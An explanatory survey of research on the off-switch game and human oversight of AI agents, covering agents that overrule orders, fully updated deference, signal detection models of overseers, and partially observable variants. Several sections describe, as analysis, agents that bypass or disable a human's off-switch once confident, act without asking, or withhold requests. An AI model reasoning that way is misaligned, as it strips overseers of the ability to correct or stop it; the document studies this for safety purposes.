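Jeon and colleagues intend the agent to learn about more than the action that was interrupted. If the human switches off a household robot just as it is about to cross a rug, the robot can infer something about rugs and plan other routes. It can also learn from her choice to use the switch rather than push it aside or speak to it, which suggests that stopping was the better remedy. These inferences depend on identifying her options correctly. If she did nothing because she was out of the room, for example, her inaction does not mean she approved. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer may guess wrongly what a person was choosing between, and that an agent with a wrong model of her may end up with a worse idea of what she wants than a designer could have written by hand.

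### Agents that may overrule an order

In the off-switch game, a press is final, but the agent in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) can decide whether to follow an order. In each round of the paper's simulations, the human orders one of ten actions, each with random scores on ten features. Her preferences are fixed weights on those features, and the agent doesn't know these weights. She chooses by the logistic rule with β = 2. The agent estimates her weights from all her orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate.

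The agent soon earned more for the human than one that always obeyed, because it could average out her mistakes, but it also obeyed her less and less. Milli and colleagues prove that, once an agent of this kind has learned her preferences, it follows an order only when that order is the best available, and that the ideal agent obeys every order if and only if she never errs. When the human made more mistakes, the agent gained more in the end by correcting them, but it took longer to learn from her.

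These results assume that the agent has the right model of the human, so Milli and colleagues also tested agents with a wrong one. A wrong β made no difference to an agent that used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the human's orders most probable. Her choices depend only on the ratio of the weights to β, so a wrong β scales all the estimated weights equally and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A wrong β can change what the ideal Bayesian agent does, because that agent combines her orders with its prior belief, and β determines how much the orders count, as in the example of the press.

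Errors about what the human cares about did more damage. When the agent's model lacked some of the features that mattered to her, the agent obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed, because an order looks like a mistake to an agent that can't represent the reason for it. An agent whose model had superfluous features obeyed more than it needed to but still outperformed the one that always obeyed.

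Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy. If the agent's model is right, the maximum-likelihood agent should follow almost any first order, because some set of preferences would nearly always make that order the best choice. They had the agent obey the first ten orders regardless and check how often this held. If it held too rarely, the agent concluded that its model was faulty and kept obeying. This version did better when the model was missing features and no worse otherwise. The test works for missing features in a simulation where the human follows the logistic rule, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

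### Preferences sent in advance

In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the human first sends the agent a list of preferences. The agent uses the list to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to act, do nothing or ask. Δ depends on the uncertainty that remains after the agent has read the list.

The results for this more realistic agent match those of the original game. An uncertain agent always does at least as well by asking a rational human. An agent with no uncertainty is indifferent about asking a rational human and never asks one who errs. If the agent is uncertain and the human errs, whether the agent should ask depends on the numbers. The same pattern holds if the human has several competing aims that she cannot reduce to a single utility. If she may be unable to rank the two options, asking yields a pair of payoffs. A strict agent then asks only if the lower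 payoff beats its alternatives, while a lenient agent asks if the higher one does.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and a list of 30 noisy choices, to compare four methods of estimating the human's utility. The method that produced a single best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, never led the agent to ask. This follows from their theorem, because such an agent acts as if it were certain and its human makes errors. The other three methods led the agent to ask in some cases and differed little from one another. The result for the single best estimate is still a useful warning, because many machine-learning systems produce such estimates.

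A rational human has no reason to lie in her list, since the agent uses it to serve her. But Benavoli and colleagues note that if noise makes the worse option look better to a human, she has a reason in a single game to mislead the agent into sharing her mistake.

They also consider communication that has a cost, c. The agent then asks only if Δ is at least c, so an agent that is certain never asks, even if the human is rational. Even a small cost can stop an uncertain agent from asking. When the agent is 90 per cent sure about the hotel, asking a rational human is worth only 0.5, and the bother of answering a message might easily outweigh that. Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values her off-switch not to penalise the agent for contacting her. But the contact may be a real burden to her. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on how deference depends on the assumptions of such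 games, describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up each mug and rinses each plate. Its owner would find it practically useless, and an agent that cared about her time would ask less often.

### Deference and usefulness

Since Δ grows with σ², a designer could strengthen an agent's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game in which the agent sees a noisy signal of what a customer wants, and the designer can make it treat the signal as less reliable than it is. This strengthened the agent's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it reduced the agent's value to the customer. Her payoff was highest when the agent's uncertainty was exactly what Bayes' rule gives.

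The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. Suppose that one of ten actions is worth 10 to the human, the other nine are worth −10, and the agent can propose only one. Its evidence identifies the good action 90 per cent of the time. If the agent trusts this evidence and the human is rational, the expected payoff is 9. If the agent is built to ignore the evidence, it proposes an action at random and the expected payoff falls to 1. With only two actions, the payoff would fall to 5. A rational human prevents any harm by refusing every bad proposal, but when the agent picks at random from ten actions, she has to refuse nine times out of ten, and a less rational human might let some of those proposals through.

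### Neth's objections

Neth argues that none of this amounts to a guarantee. He disputes the claim, made by Russell among others, that uncertainty about human preferences could make AI provably beneficial.

Neth begins with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analogy between waiting and gathering free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts the assumption about updating, and he also questions whether designers will want agents that maximise expected utility. Some may prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, as many people do. Such an agent can rationally avoid information, because it also gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact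 ones can avoid information too.

How much this matters depends on whether any of these theories describes real systems. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. This weakens the original theorem at least as much as it weakens his examples of agents that avoid information.

His other objection, which applies even to ordinary agents, is that the human may lie or deceive herself, or the agent may mishear her. In the example where the agent is 90 per cent sure about the hotel, it does better to book without asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent. This is the same as the reliability threshold of 98.8 per cent, because a wrong answer has the same effect on Δ whether she chose badly or the agent misheard. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently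 confident agent will bypass her.

Neth's example also shows the difference between learning the human's answer and deferring to it. If 2 per cent of answers are misleading, waiting for the human's decision is worth 39.7 and booking at once is worth 40. An agent that could hear her answer and then choose for itself would also get 40, because it would book regardless of her answer. Good's theorem still holds for this agent, since listening does it no harm, but the human has no control over what it does.

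One reply, also the view of Milli and colleagues, is that an agent should not always obey a human who makes mistakes. Neth agrees that the agent reasons correctly from its own beliefs, and if its prior belief is sensible, an outside observer might approve of its decision. But the off-switch was meant to protect people when designers fail to specify what they want. If the agent defers only when its prior is sensible, the designers have to get the prior right instead, and that may be just as hard. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an agent has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the agent is confident enough that people won't mind, it goes ahead without asking.

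Neth argues that even if such cases were rare, a single one could be irreversible, and that misleading signals about preferences are common. He also thinks designers could not solve the problem by making agents ignore the possibility of error, because an agent needs an accurate picture of human psychology for much of its work. He concludes that we can prove an agent will defer if we make strong assumptions, but real agents may not satisfy them, and we can prove very little from assumptions weak enough to cover most agents.

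Neth is right about the guarantee. The formula for Δ already implies this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves showed that an agent may bypass a noisy human. But Neth's argument doesn't show that agents would bypass people often. That depends on how confident the agents are and how often people err, and his example only works if the agent is already 90 per cent sure.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

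An agent may become that confident by doing its job. Take an agent with μ = 1 and a human who is right 95 per cent of the time. At σ = 2 she is well above the threshold of 78 per cent, so the agent waits for her. Suppose it goes on studying her preferences by other means, and its estimate stays at 1 while σ shrinks. Once σ falls below about 0.88, the threshold rises above 95 per cent and the agent stops asking her, even though she is as reliable as before. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring when it has learned all it can. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

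Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the agent might have a reason to disable its switch even before then if it could learn about U from anything besides the human's decision. It could then gather that information and decide for itself whether to act.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts how this became a dispute between two research groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised the problem as an objection to the approach of CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley. The essay illustrates it with an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it can learn from people, but no answer about colours would tell it that they don't want the paperclips.

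Supporters of the approach can reply that it is harmless for an agent to stop deferring once it knows U. It then goes ahead against the human's wishes only when she is making a mistake, which leaves her better off. If she is rational, a fully informed agent has no reason to avoid the switch, since Δ is exactly zero. On this view, the trouble comes from agents that have learned something false. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends this to human error, arguing that an agent can cope with an irrational human if it knows precisely how she is irrational, and that the harm comes from a wrong model of her or a prior that leaves out her real values.

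This reply does not solve the problem, because designers want an off-switch precisely in case they have made such a mistake. Suppose the action is harmful but the agent considers only positive values of U possible. However often the human presses the switch, E[U | press] remains positive, so the agent treats every press as a human error and Δ is always negative. Uncertainty within the wrong set of possibilities does not help, since an agent that can't decide whether U is 1 or 100 would still never wait for a human who might stop it.

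The approach has some practical merit because an agent may take a long time to learn everything it can, and it has a reason to consult people until then. The simulations with superfluous features suggest that designers can lengthen that period by including more possibilities than they think necessary. A reply to the commenter proposes that the agent should also remain uncertain about its model of the human, since nobody could remove every error from that model. Such an agent would take repeated presses as a sign that the human might be more reliable than it had assumed, but it would stop only if it also gave some probability to the action being bad.

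## Deciding from an estimate of the utility

A human rarely knows exactly what a proposed action is worth. The random utility model accounts for this, but the human in that model allows any action that looks better to her than switching the agent off. A rational human would also consider how reliable her impression is and what she believed beforehand. She would allow the action if its expected utility, given everything she knows, is at least as high as that of switching the agent off. Even if she reasons perfectly, she will sometimes allow an action that turns out to be harmful.

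### A safe case and a harmful case

Suppose that the action is either safe, with a positive utility f_L, or harmful, with a negative utility f_H. (The letters can stand for low and high hazard.) The human believes that it is harmful with probability q. Intervening costs her c, perhaps because it takes time, so she should intervene if

(1 − q) × f_L + q × f_H < −c.

Solving for q gives the threshold

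q > q* = (f_L + c) / (f_L − f_H).

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) derives this rule for a game in which neither side knows U. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the agent knows which outcomes its action is likely to produce.

In Tong's example, an operator supervises a warehouse robot, which proposes to fetch an item from the top shelf with a fast, long reach. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the operator can't see this from the floor.

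| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the rack is sound | Probability if the bracket is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The item falls | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster pick | 500 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 200 | 0.15 | 0 |

If the rack is sound, the action is worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = 430. If the bracket is broken, it is worth −700 − 140 = −840. The operator thinks there is a 0.30 chance of a hazard, so her expected utility from allowing the action is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49. Intervening loses no utility in this example, so the threshold q* is 430/1270, or about 0.34. Her estimate is below the threshold, so she allows the action, and the robot drops the item or brings down the stack nine times in ten.

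The operator's decision is reasonable given what she knows. If 30 per cent of such proposals are hazardous and she can't tell which, allowing them all earns her 49 per proposal on average, while stopping them all earns nothing. If she could see the bracket, she would stop only the hazardous ones and earn 0.70 × 430 = 301, so an inspection would be worth up to 252 to her. Without one, her shutdown policy π(U) is 1 whether or not the proposal is hazardous, the same as that of someone who approves everything. These results assume that she learns nothing from the robot's decision to ask.

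Her decision is close. If she valued a toppled stack at −1300 instead of −1000, the expected utility would be −14 and she should press. The decision also depends on what happens after she presses. If the robot could then fetch the item slowly, for a gain of 100, pressing would be better than allowing the fast method, which has an expected utility of 49. In the formula, this gain is a negative cost, c = −100, and the threshold falls to 0.26.

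*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) makes the same point about alarms that stop an AI agent and restart its task from the beginning. In its example, the alarm lowers the success rate by five percentage points if fresh starts never succeed, makes no difference if they succeed 10 per cent of the time, and raises the rate by 35 points if they succeed 80 per cent of the time.

### An estimate on a continuous scale

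Actions usually vary in how good or bad they are. Suppose that U is normally distributed across the proposals the human sees, with mean m and variance s². She doesn't observe U, but she forms an estimate X, which equals U plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, her posterior is also normal, and its mean is

E[U | X] = (s²X + τ²m) / (s² + τ²).

This is a weighted average of her estimate and the value of a typical proposal. The noisier the estimate, the more she relies on what is typical. She allows the action if the average is at least zero, which means that s²X + τ²m ≥ 0, or

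X ≥ −mτ²/s².

If proposals are good on average, the cut-off is negative, so she allows some actions that look slightly bad, because that impression is more likely to be wrong than right. If proposals are bad on average, she stops some actions that look slightly good.

For an action of utility U, her estimate is normal with mean U and standard deviation τ. The probability that it reaches the cut-off is

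π(U) = Φ((U + mτ²/s²) / τ).

This is the probit policy, shifted sideways by mτ²/s². Matějka and McKay's logistic policy has a similar shift, because the human in their model also favours the option that is usually best.

The table shows the effect of the error when m = 2 and s = 4. The last column is the average payoff per proposal when she follows the rule.

| τ | Lowest estimate she allows | Allows U = −3 | Allows U = 3 | Average payoff |
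|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.79 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 2.75 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 11% | 96% | 2.64 |
| 4 | −2 | 40% | 89% | 2.40 |
| 8 | −8 | 73% | 92% | 2.12 |

With τ = 4, she allows an action worth −3 whenever her estimate is too high by at least 1, which happens 40 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, the estimate would have to be too high by at least 2.875, which happens only 0.2 per cent of the time. As τ grows further, she gives her estimate less weight and approves almost everything, so the average payoff approaches 2, the value of a typical proposal.

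Her errors still become rarer as the harm grows. With τ = 4, she allows an action worth −10 2.3 per cent of the time. But this is reassuring only if very harmful actions also look very bad to her. The warehouse operator sees the same thing whether or not the bracket is broken, and she would be no more likely to press if the whole rack were about to collapse.

### Ignorance and noise

If m is zero, the shift disappears, and a rational human with a noisy estimate follows exactly the same policy as a noisy human who takes her impressions at face value. An analyst who has only a record of their decisions can't tell the two humans apart.

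How much a better report on each proposal helps a human depends on why she makes mistakes. If she is poorly informed and the report lowers τ from 4 to 1, she goes from allowing 40 per cent of actions worth −3 to allowing almost none. If she also chooses hastily, the same report lowers her error rate on these actions only from 43 to 24 per cent. This assumes that haste adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4 to her comparison and that she doesn't correct for it. A better report doesn't help someone whose only mistake is to press the wrong button one time in ten.

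People may also fail to notice a warning sign. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found that only 12.5 per cent of 48 physicians reported noticing that the AI system advising them had become less reliable.

One way to distinguish ignorance from noise is to change the mix of proposals. If bad proposals become more common and the human knows it, a rational human will become stricter, but a noisy human, who judges each proposal at face value, will not. When their errors are very large, the noisy human's decision is close to a coin toss, while the rational human almost always gives the answer that suits the typical proposal.

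An agent might consult the rational human but not the noisy one. Suppose the agent and the human have the same prior over U, with m = 2 and s = 4, so that acting at once is worth 2. If τ = 8, waiting for the rational human is worth 2.12, so the agent asks her. A noisy human with errors of the same size allows an action whenever her estimate of U is positive. Waiting for her is worth only 1.87, so the agent acts without asking.

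A rational human who shares the agent's prior can never make the value of waiting, Δ, negative, since she could always ignore her estimate and choose what the agent would have chosen. Δ can be negative if the agent knows more than she does. For example, an agent that is certain U is 2 expects the rational human with τ = 4 to block the action 16 per cent of the time, so it loses an expected 0.32 by waiting for her.

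### When one error costs more than the other

The human can make two mistakes. Stopping a safe action costs her a = f_L + c, the benefit she gives up plus the cost of intervening. Allowing a harmful one costs b = −f_H − c, the harm minus what she saved by not intervening. In these terms,

q* = a / (a + b).

The probability of harm at which the human should switch off the agent depends only on how bad allowing harm is relative to switching off a harmless agent. If the two are equally bad, she should switch it off when harm is more likely than not. If allowing harm is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. In the warehouse example, allowing harm is about twice as bad, so the threshold is about a third. A low threshold is hard to apply because she has to tell a probability of, say, half a per cent from one of 2 per cent.

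When the estimate X is continuous, the costs change the lowest value of X at which the overseer allows the action. If m = 2 and s = τ = 4, the posterior mean is 1 + X/2. With an intervention cost of 1, she allows the action when 1 + X/2 ≥ −1, so the cut-off falls from −2 to −4. She then allows 60 per cent of actions with utility −3, instead of 40 per cent.

If the overseer is more concerned about harm, the cut-off moves the other way. Suppose that the estimates are in dollars and that each dollar lost matters as much to her as ten dollars gained. She should then allow the action only if the expected gain is at least ten times the expected loss, which requires an estimate of at least about 3.1. With this cut-off she allows only 6 per cent of actions worth −3, but she blocks about half of those worth 3, up from 11 per cent. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the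 other, so she needs better information to reduce both.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists have long separated these two influences on a decision. Signal detection theory models an observer who must say whether a signal is present when the evidence is unclear. Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory* that it is the main model for experiments on the senses because it lets the experimenter estimate separately how well people can tell the cases apart and how inclined they are to say "yes". In the shutdown decision, the signal is a harmful action by the agent, and saying "yes" means pressing the off-switch.

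| The action is | The human presses | The human allows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Hit | Miss |
| Safe | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of harmful actions that she stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of safe actions that she stops. In terms of her shutdown policy, H = 1 − π(f_H) and F = 1 − π(f_L).

The evidence varies from case to case, but it tends to be higher when the action is harmful. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for harmful actions and for safe ones, in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of evidence at which she presses, measured from the midpoint between those averages. If the evidence is normal with the same spread in both cases, the formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) give

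d′ = z(H) − z(F) and k = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where k is the criterion and z is the inverse of Φ. A positive k means that she needs stronger evidence before she presses.

The human with τ = 4 stops 60 per cent of actions worth −3 and 11 per cent of those worth 3. Her sensitivity, d′, is 1.5, the gap of 6 between the actions divided by her error of 4, and her criterion, k, is 0.5. With τ = 1, d′ rises to 6. On a graph of π(U), higher sensitivity makes the curve steeper, and a change of criterion shifts it sideways. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* reports such a shift in monkeys, which chose the better-rewarded answer more often at every strength of the stimulus.

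The best criterion depends on the stakes and on how common harm is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, for a person working without a decision aid, by the values of the four outcomes. In the off-switch game, a correct rejection is worth f_L, a miss is worth f_H, and either kind of press is worth −c. The human should therefore press if

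P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | safe) > ((1 − q) / q) × (f_L + c) / (−f_H − c).

This is the same rule as q > q*, except that q here is her belief before she sees the evidence. For the warehouse operator, the right-hand side is (0.7/0.3) × (430/840), or about 1.19. If a broken rack is 20 per cent more likely to creak than a sound one, hearing a creak would justify stopping the robot.

With normally distributed evidence, her best criterion is k = ln(1.19)/d′. It approaches zero as her sensitivity rises, just as the cut-off −mτ²/s² approaches zero as her estimate improves. The next table shows what she would gain from better evidence if she always used the best criterion.

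| Sensitivity d′ | Hits | False alarms | Average payoff per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 63% | 25% | 132 |
| 2 | 82% | 14% | 214 |
| 3 | 93% | 6% | 264 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 301 |

Suppose an operator with d′ = 1 is much too suspicious and sets k at −1. She stops 93 per cent of the hazardous actions, as many as someone with d′ = 3, but she also stops 69 per cent of the safe ones. Her average payoff is 76, when it could have been 132. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. It describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

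Such tests often contain few harmful actions, which makes the estimates unstable. If an overseer stops all five harmful actions in a test, her hit rate is 100 per cent and her estimated sensitivity is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of harmful actions, which gives a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92 per cent.

Signal detection theory doesn't distinguish an ignorant overseer from a noisy one, because ignorance and noise both lower d′. Hit rates also don't measure the size of the harms she misses, so an evaluation needs to record the stakes too.

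### Combining a human with an alarm

An overseer may have an automated alarm to help her. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to study this arrangement in settings such as aircraft flight decks and power plant control rooms. They modelled the operator and the alarm as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold is not the best one for the operator and alarm together, and that designers could gain a great deal by accounting for the operator's workload.

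With the warehouse payoffs, even a good alarm can be useless to the operator. Suppose that 1 per cent of proposals are hazardous, and that the alarm catches 90 per cent of them but also sounds for 5 per cent of the safe ones. Only 15 per cent of its warnings are then genuine, which is below the operator's threshold of 34 per cent, so without other evidence she should ignore them all. If the designer makes the alarm less sensitive, so that it sounds for only 1 per cent of safe proposals, it catches 73 per cent of the hazards (assuming normally distributed evidence). But 42 per cent of its warnings are now genuine, so she should act on them.

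A designer might instead let the alarm stop the agent directly. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out an expected-value test for choosing between a person and a machine. It requires the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the costs and benefits of their decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. With the warehouse payoffs, the expected loss per proposal, compared with perfect decisions, is

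q × (miss rate) × 840 + (1 − q) × (false-alarm rate) × 430.

A human might miss 40 per cent of hazards and stop 20 per cent of safe actions, while a machine misses 10 per cent of hazards and stops 40 per cent of safe actions. If 30 per cent of proposals are hazardous, the machine is the better choice because it loses 146 per proposal and the human loses 161. If 5 per cent are hazardous, the human loses 98.5 and the machine 168, but approving everything would lose only 42, so neither should have the switch unless they can use a more lenient criterion.

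### Applications to the oversight of AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for studying how people catch an AI system's errors. They apply it to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. A researcher must choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms for unfair outputs. The off-switch game avoids this difficulty by defining a harmful action as one with a negative U, but anyone who measures a real overseer's hit rate has to decide what counts as harm.

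*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an overseer who gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. For this to work, the relevant cues must be available, and she must notice them and interpret them correctly. The warehouse operator has no access to the relevant cues, so training her to be more attentive would not help. Gaube and colleagues suggest providing cues through, for example, system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts for unusual behaviour. They add that the perceived costs of errors and interventions affect how people interpret the evidence. In the simple theory, these costs should change only how much evidence a person demands, not what she takes it to show. But an overseer who wants to avoid the paperwork after a shutdown might persuade herself that the action is safe.

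How an AI system presents its work can also move the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of words. Those who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those without AI help, but the two groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity or overall accuracy. People who explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation used roughly the same criterion as those working alone. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their criterion was no different. Because the task was a word puzzle, the study does not establish how large the shift would be when someone decides whether to switch off an AI agent.

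More detail might make an overseer too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, argues that a longer record of an agent's steps gives the overseer more to verify and lowers its threshold for rejecting work. The overseer then rejects more correct work, though it doesn't necessarily become worse at telling correct work from flawed work. On this account, labelling each excerpt with the option it describes should reduce these false alarms, which arise partly because the overseer can't tell which claim the evidence supports.

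## What a request for approval tells the human

The warehouse operator put the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent and let the robot go ahead. She did not take into account that the robot had asked her. But the robot could see the broken bracket and she could not, so its decision to ask might have given her more information than anything visible from the floor.

What a request means depends on when the agent makes one. Suppose that a proposal is harmful with probability q, and that the agent asks about a share r_H of harmful proposals and a share r_L of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm once the agent has asked is

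q × r_H / (q × r_H + (1 − q) × r_L).

If the agent asks about every proposal, a request leaves the probability that the proposal is harmful at q. If q is 30 per cent and the agent asks about 90 per cent of harmful proposals and 10 per cent of safe ones, a request raises the probability to 79 per cent. If it instead asks about 10 per cent of harmful proposals and 90 per cent of safe ones, because it drops most harmful plans without mentioning them, a request lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. The human therefore needs to know when the agent asks, and the agent needs to know how she will respond, so a model has to work out both policies together.

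### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the off-switch game to cases where each player may know something the other doesn't. The state of the world is random, and the human and the agent each receive an observation that depends on it. As in the original game, the agent then acts, waits or switches itself off, and both players receive the same payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

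In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent writes either legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Both kinds are equally likely, and only the agent knows which it has written. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

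| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a computer with version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails.

Suppose the agent always waits. Its request then gives the human no information about the code, so she must decide by its average payoff. On version 1.0 the average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and she presses the switch. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and she lets the code run. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

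The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. If the human keeps the same rule, the code runs in every case except the one that would crash her computer, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. If they could share what they know, they would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so these policies recover most of what they lose by not sharing it.

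The human in this game is rational, yet the agent sometimes bypasses her. If it asked her about legacy code, she would press the switch on version 1.0, where the code works, and allow version 2.0, where it fails. Waiting would be worth (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 and acting at once is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so Δ, the value of waiting relative to acting, is −1.5. For modern code, Δ is +2.5. Her rule makes sense given the risk of modern code, but it is wrong for both versions of legacy code. In the original game, Δ could never be negative with a rational human, because she knew everything relevant that the agent knew.

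A human who understands the agent's policy can infer from a request that the code is modern. If she has version 1.0, she then expects a loss of 5 instead of 1. In this game, the inference makes her more confident in a decision she would have made anyway, but in other games it changes the decision.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state beyond what the other player has observed. If the agent's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always waits. If the human's is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never waits. Both results hold even when neither player knows the whole state, because the better-informed player can make any decision that the two could have made together.

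In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the agent's observation is redundant. The opposite case, in which the agent has learned everything the human knows, including what she wants, is more troubling for anyone who wants a working off-switch. Such an agent has no need to consult her, which is again the problem of fully updated deference.

An agent that can report its whole observation can always wait, because the human then knows everything the agent knows. In the File Deletion Game, the agent would only have to report "legacy" or "modern". If the human can report her whole observation instead, the agent never needs to wait.

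### More information, fewer requests

Garber and colleagues show that the agent may ask less often as the human becomes better informed. In a second variant of the game, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

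First suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she presses the switch. If it is 2, she allows the code. The agent's best policy is to ask about both types, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, the expected payoff rises to 4/3. In the best pair of policies, she presses the off switch only on version 1.0, and the agent asks about code B but runs code A without asking. Her rule gains 3 whenever the agent asks about code B on version 1.1. But the rule is wrong for code A, because it would block a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allow a loss of 2 on version 1.1. If the agent still asked about both types, the payoff would be only 7/6.

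Giving the agent less information can also make it ask for approval less often. The longer 2024 version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives the example of an agent that offers to fix all the bugs in a program but may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and she knows which she is. There are three possible numbers of bugs, which are also equally likely.

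| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An agent that can count the bugs fixes them without asking if there are many, and otherwise asks for approval. A novice human approves and an expert refuses, so the pair never makes a mistake and earns 11/6. An agent that can't tell "some" bugs from "many" does best to ask only when there are few. It then wrongly fixes the bugs when there are "some" and the human is an expert, which lowers the payoff to 5/3. It asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds.

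Letting the agent send the human a short message can make it ask for approval less often. The table below follows a construction in the longer version, with one payoff raised from 2 to 3 to break a tie. The agent sees the column, and the human sees the row. The four rows are equally likely.

| She sees | A1 (25%) | A2 (25%) | A3 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| B2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
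| B3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| B4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

Without messages, the agent always asks, and the human allows the action only in row B4, for an expected payoff of 7.5. If the agent can send one of two messages with its request, it does best to use them to tell the human whether it has observed A1 or A2, where mistakes greatly reduce the payoff. That leaves no message for A3, so the agent acts there without asking. It now asks only half the time, and the payoff is 9.875. If it also asked in A3, it would have to reuse one of the messages, lowering the payoff to 9.75. With three messages, it can describe its observation fully and always asks again, for a payoff of 10.375.

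Taking away the human's ability to send messages can have the same effect. In another of these examples, the agent asks for approval in 40 per cent of cases when she can first send it one of two messages, and in 20 per cent when she can't.

In all these games, better information or more communication never lowers the highest payoff the pair can reach. New information lets them separate good cases from bad in new ways, and the best way may involve more waiting or less. A designer who counts requests could therefore mistake an improvement for a loss of control. Garber and colleagues themselves ask how often real tasks look like these examples, and the question remains open.

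An agent that bypasses the human to maximise their shared payoff still gives reason to worry because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff function may not capture all of her preferences. If she also cares about being asked, or if the function leaves out some kind of harm, the pair of policies with the highest payoff may not be best for her.

### A human who ignores the request

To follow the best pair of policies, the human has to know the agent's policy and work out what each request implies. Finding the pair is also NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who decides only from her own observation and treats requests as uninformative. They model her as reasoning one step, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps about each other.

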